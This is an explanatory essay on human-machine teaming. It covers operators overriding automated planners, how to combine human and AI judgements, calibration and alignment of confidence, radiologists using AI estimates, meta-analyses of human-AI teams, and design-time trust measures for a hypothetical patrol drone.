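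Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often the planner prompted operators to replan. Rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen the system's performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude towards unmanned aircraft, while people with video game experience tended to work with the planner more and did better.

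*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) appears to report the same experiment in more detail. Prompts to review new schedules came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Only 9 of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to review the schedules when prompted. These 9 outperformed the other 22, and they changed about 30% of the schedules the planner proposed rather than accepting them all.

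The researchers compared these 9 people with one operator who accepted every schedule immediately. The 9 found at least 20% more targets at every prompting rate, and up to 50% more. They also covered up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when they came every 120 seconds. There was no detectable difference in how well the vehicles tracked targets already found, or in how many hostile targets the team destroyed.

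The planner's design helps explain where people were useful. It could calculate search paths only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grew exponentially with the length of the path. A vehicle might therefore follow the best short path through an area with few targets left. An operator looking at the whole map could instead send it to a distant area that nobody had searched. The operator could add little to tracking, which depended more on fast, precise calculation.

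The 50% figure comes from the best-performing third of the participants, at the prompting rate where their advantage was greatest, so it is not a fair estimate of what an average operator would contribute. The obedient operator also never created search tasks, so much of the advantage may have come from giving the planner new tasks rather than from changing its schedules. Still, the experiment shows that accepting every plan was a poor strategy for finding targets, even though each plan was the planner's best answer to the problem its formula described.

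Later experiments let operators choose how often the planner prompted them, and most changed the rate. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that operators favoured particular intervals whatever rate they started with, and that more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but track them less well. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, nevertheless report that the starting rate significantly influenced the rates people chose, so operators' preferences may depend partly on the default setting.

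### Letting operators change the objective

If a planner's formula leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight, an obvious remedy is to let the operator change the formula during the mission. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 30 participants in the same kind of simulation. One group had a planner with a fixed objective. A second group could choose one of five priorities at a time: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The third group could choose any combination of the five.

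A ticked priority had a weight of 1 in the formula, and most unticked ones had a weight of 0.05. Suppose plan X scores 0.6 for coverage and 0.2 for tracking, and plan Y scores 0.5 and 0.9. With only coverage ticked, X totals 0.61 and Y about 0.55, so the planner proposes X and gives up most of the tracking for a little more coverage. With both ticked, it proposes Y, which totals 1.4 against 0.8 for X. An operator who forgot that tracking was unticked would find plan X very strange.

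The group that could tick several priorities answered questions about the mission more accurately than the fixed-objective group. Its members also rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other two groups rated theirs. But they were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules, and all three groups did about equally well on the overall mission.

The group limited to one priority had more mixed results. In one of the two missions, the rules for the first five minutes put finding new targets first, and this group found more of them than the others did. But it also included the only three people who destroyed a hostile target when the rules forbade it. Its members changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could tick several boxes. Clare and colleagues think these frequent changes probably led to the errors.

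Some participants found the plans illogical even when they could change the objective. One complained that the planner left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed to be idle. Another wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The researchers conclude that plans that looked illogical reduced operators' trust, whatever their quality. They base this on comments from a few participants, who had about 45 minutes of training and knew little about the planner's constraints. A vehicle that looks idle may be waiting for a task that starts later or may lack the fuel for one nearby, and the participants could not easily tell such cases from real mistakes.

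Earlier work that Clare and colleagues also describe suggests why it is hard to write down a person's objective in advance. Hanson and colleagues observed that operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought about their overall goals and tactics rather than numbers to optimise. Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network, argued that a formula written beforehand could hardly capture everything a human scheduler takes into account. Their program proposed workable schedules even when none could meet every constraint, and left the user to choose and repair one.

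In an experiment by Forest and colleagues, six participants used different versions of a program to plan missions for several unmanned aircraft. The experimenters encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time taken. By those two measures, the best plans came from a version in which participants couldn't change the objective. Yet participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control, and trusted its solutions more. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, including how much risk they were willing to accept. Their changes made the plans worse by the experimenters' measures, but a commander who cared about losing aircraft might have preferred the participants' plans.

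## Combining judgements when each side knows something the other does not

The officer in the helicopter example knew about the village, the planner had the current threat map, and a good decision needed both. Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) names two ideas behind it, that the partners may have different information or different abilities.

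A doctor who has talked to a patient has information that an X-ray program lacks. The program may have an ability she lacks, such as picking out faint patterns in the same image. A hospital can sometimes remove the difference in information by giving the program the patient's notes, but the difference in ability would remain. Complementarity can be established only by comparing results afterwards, so an operator can't tell during her shift whether she is improving on the machine.

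### How much a second judgement can add

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The person gets 20% wrong and the machine 10%. How well they could do together depends on how much their errors overlap.

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only the machine right | Only the person right | Both wrong | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine error is also a human error | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
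| Errors are independent | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 98% |
| Errors never coincide | 700 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

A team gets the best possible score if it always knows whom to believe when the person and the machine disagree. If the person is wrong on 20% of the questions, the machine is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% (20% × 10%), so the team could reach 98%. If the person also gets wrong every question the machine gets wrong, the team can't score higher than the machine's own 90%.

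When the person and the machine make different errors, the team's best possible score rises, but it is harder to know whom to believe. If every machine error is also a human error, the team can reach its best possible score by always following the machine. If the errors are independent, the two disagree on 260 of the 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 180 of those. The person then has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly for the team to beat the machine's 90%. If she tossed a coin each time, the team would score 85%, worse than the machine alone.

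When a person and a machine disagree, the person needs some sign of which answer to believe in each case. Her own sense of how hard the case is may not help, because error consistency between people and image classifiers is low. If the machine's answer rests on data she can't see, she can't check the evidence either.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether the machine's stated confidence could serve as this sign. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice rounds, each worker judged 40 people, first answering alone and then choosing between their own answer and the machine's. Only some workers saw how confident the machine was.

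Workers who saw the machine's confidence relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every level. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better trust calibration, though they measured reliance. Seeing the confidence did not make workers' final answers more accurate. Workers alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the machine, and they were less accurate than the machine at every level of its confidence, so using their own judgement when its confidence was low did not help. When the machine was highly confident, they had usually given the same answer already. The researchers suggest that workers and the machine made errors on largely the same cases.

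Some workers also had information that the machine lacked. The researchers told them that their version of the machine had no data on marital status. This made no significant difference to how often they switched to the machine's answer. However, the machine was 83% accurate in testing without marital status and 84% with it, so the extra fact added very little. Each combination of conditions also had only nine workers, too few to detect a modest effect.

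A team can also pool the evidence behind two answers instead of choosing between them. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor's examination and a program's scan each raise the chance to 40% for one patient. On either result alone, the patient is probably healthy. But each result multiplies the odds of disease by six, so if the two are independent, together they raise the chance to 80%. By pooling its evidence, the team can be right about a patient whom both members would have misjudged. To do this, the doctor needs to know the program's probability as well as its answer, and what that probability means for the patients she is unsure about.

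### When calibrated confidence misleads

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that calibrated confidence may not be enough for combining a machine's judgement with a person's when the person has private information.

Suppose a program estimates the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Before she sees its figure, a doctor who has also read the patient's notes judges pneumonia to be likely or unlikely. Old scars can look like pneumonia on an X-ray, and the notes mention them, but the program has only the image. Out of 400 patients, these have pneumonia:

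| Doctor's own judgement | Program gives 30% | Program gives 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 15 of 100 (15%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Likely | 45 of 100 (45%) | 138 of 160 (86%) |

The program's confidence is calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients it rates at 30% have pneumonia, and so do 140 of the 200 it rates at 70%. The doctor's judgement is also informative. But among the patients she thinks are unlikely to have pneumonia, those the program rates at 70% are less likely to have it than those it rates at 30%, because many in the 70% group have scars.

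Suppose a further test is worthwhile if the chance of pneumonia is above 10%. The doctor should test everyone except the 40 patients whom she thinks unlikely to have it and the program rates at 70%. Hardly anyone would choose that rule, because it means testing patients the program rates at 30% but not these 40, whom it rates at 70%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who acts at one level of confidence would also act at a higher one. Such a doctor can do no better than test all 400 patients, including the 40 who don't need it.

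They propose a condition, called alignment, that rules out this problem. If h is the doctor's confidence and b is the program's, their confidence is perfectly aligned when:

if h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, then P(ill | h, b) ≤ P(ill | h′, b′)

Perfect alignment requires that if the person and the program are each at least as confident of illness in a second group of patients as in a first, the second group is at least as likely to be ill. The figures in the table violate this condition by 10 percentage points, since the chance of illness falls from 15% to 5% when the program's confidence rises. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment, at least one of the best possible rules is one that a rational person could follow. If alignment is imperfect, the loss from following such a rule is at most proportional to the misalignment.

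Engineers can improve alignment by calibrating the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In this example, the program would display 15% or 5% for patients she thinks unlikely to have pneumonia, and 45% or 86% for the rest. She could then test everyone above 10%.

This requires the doctor to enter her own judgement before she sees the program's figure, and the engineers to have enough past cases at each level of her confidence. The new figure already takes her judgement into account, so if she lowered it because of her doubts, she would make the mistake of counting them twice.

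The theorem covers only people who decide from the two confidence levels alone. A doctor who remembers that a patient has scars can discount the program's figure for that patient and do better than any rule based on "likely" and "unlikely". Misalignment is therefore a bigger problem when people can't say why they disagree with the machine.

As a first check against real decisions, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks. Participants' confidence generally moved with the machine's, whatever they had thought at first, as the theory assumes. They did better with the machine's advice than alone on all four tasks. They outperformed the machine only at identifying US cities in photographs, the task with the best alignment. Alignment was worst for predicting income, where the largest violation was about 30 percentage points. But the tasks differ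 in many ways besides alignment, and the researchers advise treating the result with caution.

### Testing alignment with a card game

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card picked at random from the pile. They then saw a machine's calibrated confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess.

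The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards people saw. In the worst-aligned group, they biased the sample towards the machine's figure. Participants tended to see too few red cards when the pile had more than the figure implied, and too many when it had fewer. So when the machine gave the same figure for two piles, a participant could easily feel surer of red about the pile with fewer red cards. The largest alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 in a group with unbiased samples and 0.10 in a group with samples biased away from the machine's figure.

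Participants whose first guess went against the pile's majority colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to correct it in the two better-aligned groups. However, these groups had also seen different cards, so the quality of their own information varied along with alignment.

A fourth group provides a fairer test of the remedy. Its members saw cards biased in the same way as those shown to the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the machine's figures using data from 302 other participants. Recalibration reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Final guesses improved by only about 2 percentage points, and there was only weak evidence that recalibration helped people whose first guess was wrong. The researchers expect more calibration data or finer adjustments to have a larger effect, but they have not yet shown this.

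Alignment may also make a good rule easier to learn. If a doctor has three levels of confidence and a program can display 100 different figures, there are 300 combinations, and each could need its own decision. Under perfect alignment, she needs to learn only three cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, bound how much a learner loses while learning the rule. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of machine confidence and T cases, the loss without alignment can be at least of the order of √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps it to the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on the number of machine confidence levels.

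The proofs assume that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, which doctors and operators often don't.

### Exchanging estimates until the two agree

Recalibration adjusts the machine's estimate to the person's judgement in one step. The person and the machine could instead exchange estimates and revise them in response to each other until they agree.

Suppose a technician and a monitoring program are judging whether a pump is about to fail. The program measures vibration too slight for her to feel, and she can smell burning, which the program has no sensor for. Both have access to the same records of 200 past cases:

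| | No burning smell | Burning smell |
|---|---|---|
| Low vibration | 3 of 150 failed | 3 of 10 failed |
| High vibration | 9 of 30 failed | 9 of 10 failed |

Today the vibration is high and the technician smells burning. The exchange could go like this:

1. The program has only the vibration to go on, so it gives a 45% chance of failure (18 of 40 cases).
2. The technician would have said 60% from the smell alone (12 of 20). But the program gives 45% only when vibration is high, so she looks up cases with both signs and answers 90%.
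3. With high vibration and no smell, her answer would have been 30%. The program can therefore infer that she smells burning, and it changes its estimate to 90% as well.

They have reached the best estimate their combined observations allow, although neither shared what it had observed. Averaging their first estimates would have given about 53%.

The classical theory of such exchanges assumes two perfect Bayesian reasoners who start from the same known probabilities. The officer and the machine in the aircraft example started from 2% and 30%, so they would not meet this condition. Newer research, including *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), studies exchanges that don't need perfect reasoners. The proofs in the earlier paper measure how much one party's estimate improves on the other's previous one, over the cases where they still disagree. If every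 round of disagreement has to improve the estimates by some minimum amount, the disagreements must eventually end, because estimates can only improve so far.

*Collaborative Prediction* proves that protocols of this kind can pool the two parties' information after a few rounds. One version makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. A simpler version assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

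A person and a machine can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise. A technician can see one switch and a program has a sensor on the other. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, regardless of the other's position. Both estimate a 50% chance that the lamp is on, so they agree, although they could work out whether it is on by sharing the switch positions.

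*Collaborative Prediction* rules out cases like this with weak-learning assumptions. Roughly, if the two parties' data are useful together, at least one party's data must be of some use alone. The pump meets this condition, since vibration and smell each help, but the lamp doesn't. The paper also shows that when two perfect Bayesians agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best linear formula that uses both parties' data. This guarantee is worthless for the lamp, because no linear formula does better than always estimating 50%.

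These are mathematical results, and a real technician may not respond as they require. In the pump example, the technician had to treat 45% as evidence of what the program had measured. If she had split the difference, or given in because she was busy, she and the program would have agreed sooner but exchanged less information.

### Radiologists, patient histories and an AI that saw only the X-ray

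*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals combine a machine's estimate with information the machine lacks. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of medical conditions in chest X-rays from 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, and the researchers told the radiologists this. In one version of the experiment, each radiologist read every patient's X-ray in all four ways, at least two weeks apart.

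For each patient, the researchers compared the estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history. By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. A statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the participants, so using both could have improved accuracy.

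The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard on average. The AI's probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy, although radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, but less accurate when it gave one in the middle range. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

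Agarwal and colleagues explain this by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it came from an X-ray they had already read. The model that best fits their behaviour is approximately:

odds after = (own odds)^0.88 × (likelihood ratio of the AI's figure)^0.26

Both exponents would be 1 for an ideal reasoner, and her likelihood ratio would leave out anything she had already taken into account.

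Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The AI then gives a figure that is twice as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, but that figure reflects only the same shadow. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 30%, but the model predicts that she will move to about 36%. If the AI has instead detected something she missed, and its figure is ten times as common among ill patients, she should move to 81%, but the model predicts only 46%. In the model, the same habits make her overreact to evidence she has already counted and underreact to new evidence.

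The researchers also worked out who should handle each case, given the AI's estimate. If radiologists keep combining information as they did in the experiment, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its estimate. For one common finding, airspace opacity, a radiologist should be involved in about half of cases when a missed diagnosis is very harmful, usually without AI assistance. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

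These results come from one academic algorithm, published in 2019, and from radiologists who had seen only fifty examples of its output beforehand. The experiment doesn't show how well they would combine the information after a year of feedback. Individual results also varied a lot around the average, and 48% of radiologists did better with the AI's help. The standard for a correct answer was expert opinion rather than confirmed disease, though the main results held under several other ways of constructing that standard.

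*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why overlapping information makes complementarity harder to achieve. In its model, complementarity is possible only if a machine becomes good enough to help a person before it becomes good enough to replace her. A weak machine can do more harm than good because people misuse its advice, and a very strong one does better alone. The range of ability between these two points narrows as the machine's information overlaps more with the person's. A commander who wants a machine to work with operators may therefore gain more from adding a sensor the operators lack than from a slightly better reading of the images they already see.

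In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether people combine information better when prompted to consider relevant facts that a model has no access to. In their online experiment, the prompts changed how participants combined those facts with the model's output, but didn't necessarily make their predictions better. This fits the radiology results, since those radiologists also knew what the AI lacked. A radiologist can know that a program hasn't seen the patient's history without knowing whether that history should move the program's estimate from 40% to 35% or to 5%.

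Past cases can help answer that. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a way to measure how much information each party's decisions contain that the other has not used. In the pneumonia example, the program's 30% splits into 15% and 45% once the doctor's judgement is included, so she adds information about those patients. A hospital could run this check on its own records before deciding who should see whose estimate.

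### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 such experiments. It reported them as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

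Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. They found much the same pattern. People did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

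These two findings are compatible. If a person scores 60% alone, a machine scores 90% alone and the pair scores 80%, the pair does 20 points better than the person but 10 points worse than the machine. The 2026 analysis found that people gained most from AI when it was better at the task than they were. Comparing the pair with the better of the two may also slightly understate the benefit of teaming up, because the higher scorer in a small experiment has often been a little lucky.

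Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better, relative to both people alone and the better of the two, when each did different parts of the work. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists and AI should mostly handle separate cases. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their analysis of divided work is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

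AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they acknowledge was a small audit. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular team. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI's performance alone. Without it, a result can show that AI helped people, but not whether the team did better than the AI would have alone.

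## Calibrating trust at design time

Before a machine goes into service, its designers can measure how well it works on its own under different conditions, which an operator can't do during a shift. The Defense Science Board wants designers to establish trustworthiness at this stage and to build in indicators that let people judge it once the machine is in use. Operators can match their trust to the test results only if they receive them.

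Suppose a company is building a drone to patrol a mountain valley at night. It flies a set route, looks for people with an infrared camera, and sends its operator a flag and a picture when it finds someone. She can then send a foot patrol to check.

### What each teammate senses and assumes

The design team can start by writing down what each teammate can observe and what each takes for granted.

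| Teammate | Can observe | Takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Heat; its own position, from satellite signals | A warm shape of the right size is a person; almost nobody but smugglers is out at 3 a.m. |
| Operator | The drone's pictures; radio messages | A flag means the drone has found something suspicious |
| Foot patrol | Whatever they can see and hear; what people tell them | The operator has already ruled out shepherds |

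In this case, nobody has ruled out shepherds. The operator assumes the drone has, and the patrol assumes the operator has. Each assumption looks harmless alone, so the team needs to see both together.

Listing the sensors is easy, but people rarely notice their own assumptions. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written for the US research organisation MITRE, recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. It suggests asking when the present system gives unreliable information (radios that fail in a canyon, for instance) and what local knowledge an automated teammate would need. A former member of the patrol would probably soon mention the shepherds.

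Interviews won't uncover the assumptions a neural network has picked up from its training data, because nobody chose them. If the drone has learned that people walk on paths, the engineers may find out only by testing it on people who walk elsewhere.

### Who depends on whom

The next step is to work out where the teammates depend on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for this called interdependence analysis. It starts from capacity, which is everything a teammate needs to do a task alone, including knowledge, skills, energy and time. Dependence is hard when a teammate lacks some of that capacity and another supplies it. It is soft when the teammate could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle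 soft dependence.

The designers break the job into tasks and colour each cell of a table. For the teammate doing the task, green means it can do it, yellow that it isn't fully reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. For the teammate who helps, green means help would make the work more efficient, yellow that it would make it more reliable, orange that the task can't be done without it, and red that no help is possible. Part of the drone's table might look like this:

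| Task | Drone | Operator's help |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route | Green: can do it alone | Green: knows which paths people use this month, so can shorten the search |
| Find people | Yellow: mistakes warm rocks for people | Yellow: can reject some false flags |
| Judge who they are | Orange: can count them and track them | Orange: has to supply the local knowledge |

The designers then repeat the exercise with the operator doing each task and the drone helping, which gives them a second way to run the patrol if the first fails.

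Johnson and colleagues derive three kinds of requirement from the table. Observability means that teammates can see the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that a teammate's actions are regular enough for others to plan around. Their definition of predictability includes legibility, which planning researchers treat separately. Directability means that teammates can influence one another, through orders or just warnings. All three apply in both directions, so the drone may also need to know what the operator is doing.

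In a search for people, observability could mean displaying the ground temperature beside each flag, since the operator can't see heat. The drone could be predictable by always circling a new flag for one minute before moving on, so that she knows how long she has to answer. To make it directable, the engineers could let her dismiss a flag or order another pass. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply adding more of all three, because too much information can be as bad as too little.

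Each remedy can create a new dependency. A guide dog gives a blind person a way to find a clear path, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. If the operator is to judge who the people are, the drone has to send her pictures, so the team now depends on a radio link that the ridge may block. The designers have to decide what the drone does when the link is blocked. In an earlier project by Fong, a robot asked its human partner questions such as whether the objects ahead were rocks, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. An operator who doesn't know about such a rule may think the machine will wait for her answer when it will decide without her.

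Johnson and colleagues used their method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA contest in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks. The contest was a demanding trial, but the teams also differed in their programmers and algorithms, so the ranking can't be used to isolate what a design method contributed. The method also depends on what the designers know. If none of them has considered that the drone might mistake warm rocks for people, they will colour its ability to find people green.

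### Stating the operating envelope

The operating envelope, the range of conditions for which the team designs and tests the drone, should be specific enough for an operator to act on. McDermott and colleagues want a machine to convey when people can rely on it, when they need to watch it more closely, and when its performance isn't acceptable. For the drone, that could become:

| Condition | Rely on it | Check every flag | Don't use it |
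|---|---|---|---|
| Ground temperature | Below 15 °C | 15–25 °C | Above 25 °C |
| Wind | Below 20 knots | 20–30 knots | Above 30 knots |
| Age of the path map | Under 3 months | 3–12 months | Over a year |
| People with a reason to be out | None expected | Herds on the move | Evacuation |

The last row is easy to forget because no sensor measures it. Even when the drone is working perfectly, in cool still air with a new map, it can send a patrol after forty shepherds.

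An envelope also helps only if the operator can tell whether the machine is inside it. One example in the MITRE guide is an automatic landing system certified for crosswinds of up to 10 knots. A pilot can look up the wind, but the drone's operator has no such source for the temperature of a hillside, so the designers have to give her a reading or state the limit in terms she can check, such as hours since sunset.

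The Defense Science Board adds that boundaries depend on the situation and may shift over time, sometimes in ways that violate the original design assumptions. Conditions can also interact, so the drone might cope with ground at 14 °C or a 19-knot wind but not both at once.

### Testing at the edges and under deception

Four conditions at three levels each make 81 combinations. Sixty test flights in each would total 4,860, which would take more than 13 years at one a night. The Board therefore recommends simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically, and then testing the real system at the extremes to see whether its behavior matches the simulation.

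This works only if the simulation accurately models the conditions that affect the machine's performance. If it makes sun-warmed rocks too cold, the drone will pass every simulated test but may fail on the first warm night in the field. The Board found that some defence programmes build models early but don't update them as the design changes.

Even after 60 flights on warm ground without a serious mistake, the team can be 95% confident only that the drone's failure rate there is below about 5%. After 30 such flights, the limit is about 10%. These limits follow from the chance of getting through n flights without a serious mistake, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each flight has a probability p of one and flights are independent. With p at 5% and n at 60, that chance is about 0.05.

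These calculations assume that the failures happen by chance, but an opponent can cause them. Suppose the drone misses 2% of the people who cross the valley, and everyone it misses is wearing a foil blanket. Smugglers who discover this can buy blankets, and the drone will then miss all of them, even though the 2% was correct for the people who crossed during the tests.

For this reason the Board wants red teaming at every stage, from the first concept to use in the field. In red teaming, an independent group attacks the system as an enemy would. The drone's red team might hide people under foil, put heaters on the hillside as decoys, or transmit false satellite signals to push the drone off its route. It should also try to mislead the operator. If the heaters produce thirty false flags before midnight, she may ignore a later flag that marks a real person.

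### Telling operators what the tests found

Good test results don't help if operators never learn about them. For example, operator training for the Patriot never covered the system's known misclassifications. The team could put the drone's main test results on one card.

| | Cool ground | Warm ground |
|---|---|---|
| People it finds, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| False flags per night | 1 | 24 |

In an example from McDermott and colleagues, a targeting system gives its user a 99% accuracy rate over land and a 22% miss rate over water. Separate figures for each setting are much better than an overall average, but these two measure different things. The user doesn't learn how many targets the system misses over land or how many false targets it reports over water.

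The share of flags that are right depends on how many people cross the valley, even when the drone performs equally well. On a warm night when 20 people cross, the drone raises 40 flags, and 16 of them (40%) are people. If only five people cross, it raises 28 flags, and four (14%) are people. If the designers printed 40% on the card, it would mislead the operator on the quieter night. She can estimate the share herself if she knows how often the drone misses people and raises false flags, and roughly how many people to expect.

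The card can't show her the basis for a particular flag. Under the trust requirements in the MITRE guide, users should also be able to see a machine's information sources, how certain those sources are, when they were last updated, and the assumptions behind the machine's calculations. The machine should also report relevant information it did not consider. In one example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and adds that it has not taken the wind into account. The drone's display could read "infrared only, path map from 12 March, no data on herds".

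This sort of disclosure is easy to provide, and it directly addresses the problem of a machine and a person starting from different data. An officer with an old threat map could see at once that the planner's map was newer. But disclosure doesn't guarantee good decisions. The radiologists who knew that their AI hadn't seen the patients' histories still combined its estimates badly with their own. Disclosure can help an operator decide which flags to check, but she also needs a way to get better information, such as a patrol she can send.

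The results are also useful to smugglers, since the card shows that the drone performs worst on warm nights. The Board insists that test data must not reach an adversary. A programme office could use that as a reason to withhold the results from operators too, but then operators would not learn the drone's weaknesses from the tests, while an enemy could still discover them independently.

### Training people and machine together

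Reading that the drone raises 24 false flags on a warm night does not give an operator practice in handling them. The Board says people and machines have to train together, both to work out how to use the system and to become skilled as a team across a range of missions, threats and environments.

Trainers have to choose the range of training conditions deliberately. If one night in ten is warm, an operator who trains on ten nights chosen at random has a 35% chance of never seeing the drone work on a warm night. Her trainers could instead make half the nights warm. That would exaggerate how often the drone struggles, but it would do little harm if she learns to judge the drone separately on warm and cool ground. If she only forms an overall impression, she will trust it too little.

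Training also gives operators better feedback than field experience does, because the trainers know where they placed people on the hillside and can tell the operator after every flag whether it was right. Even with such feedback, one player in the game with the AI adviser Marvin needed about 45 rounds to learn a very simple pattern. An operator who must discover the effect of ground temperature alone will need many more nights than one who starts with the card.

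The MITRE guide offers a questionnaire to check whether the operator has learned this. Users rate a system high, medium or low on how well it helps them calibrate trust. The questionnaire is useful for finding out what confuses people, but an operator can give a high rating and still be wrong about the machine. Trainers could instead show her 40 recorded flags and ask which ones were false.

### Making the machine more human-like, or its differences easier to see

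All of these steps leave the drone different from people and are meant to help its users understand the difference. The alternative is cognitive congruence, which would make the drone approach the problem more like a proficient person does.

Suppose the infrared drone finds 90% of people on cool nights and 60% on warm ones, and half the nights are warm. A more human-like version, which looks for outline and gait as a person would, finds 75% on either kind of night. The foot patrol finds 80% but can go out only every second night, and the drone doesn't fly when the patrol is out.

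| Drone | How the operator chooses the patrol's nights | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | Sends it out on warm nights | 85% |
| Infrared | Doesn't know that warmth matters | 77.5% |
| Human-like | Any night | 77.5% |

Making the drone human-like sacrifices performance on its best nights and brings no benefit, because the patrol has no bad nights for it to cover. The infrared drone is better only if the operator knows when it fails. Helping the operator tell when it works and when it fails adds 7.5 points here, and requires a thermometer, a card and some training.

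A drone whose failures depended on nine interacting conditions might be worse in practice than a weaker one the operator could predict. She can follow one rule about temperature, but Marvin's users earned less when its errors followed two rules instead of one.

The evidence for either strategy is limited. The people who learned Marvin's limits were online workers who played for cents and got quick feedback, and the case for congruence is still mostly theoretical.

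The team can choose different strategies for different parts of the machine. Replacing the infrared camera with one that sees what the operator sees would lose a lot, because different sensors are often the reason for having the machine in the first place. But a wrong assumption about who is in the valley helps only the smugglers, so the team would lose almost nothing by giving the drone the shepherds' calendar, which would bring its assumptions closer to the operator's.

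### The F-16's ground collision system

Operators can read a card before a patrol, but a fighter pilot diving towards a mountain has no time to consult anything. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) therefore needs a much simpler display. McDermott and colleagues describe two chevrons that move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system would act. Their tips touch at the last moment when a manoeuvre could still save the aircraft, and the system pulls up.

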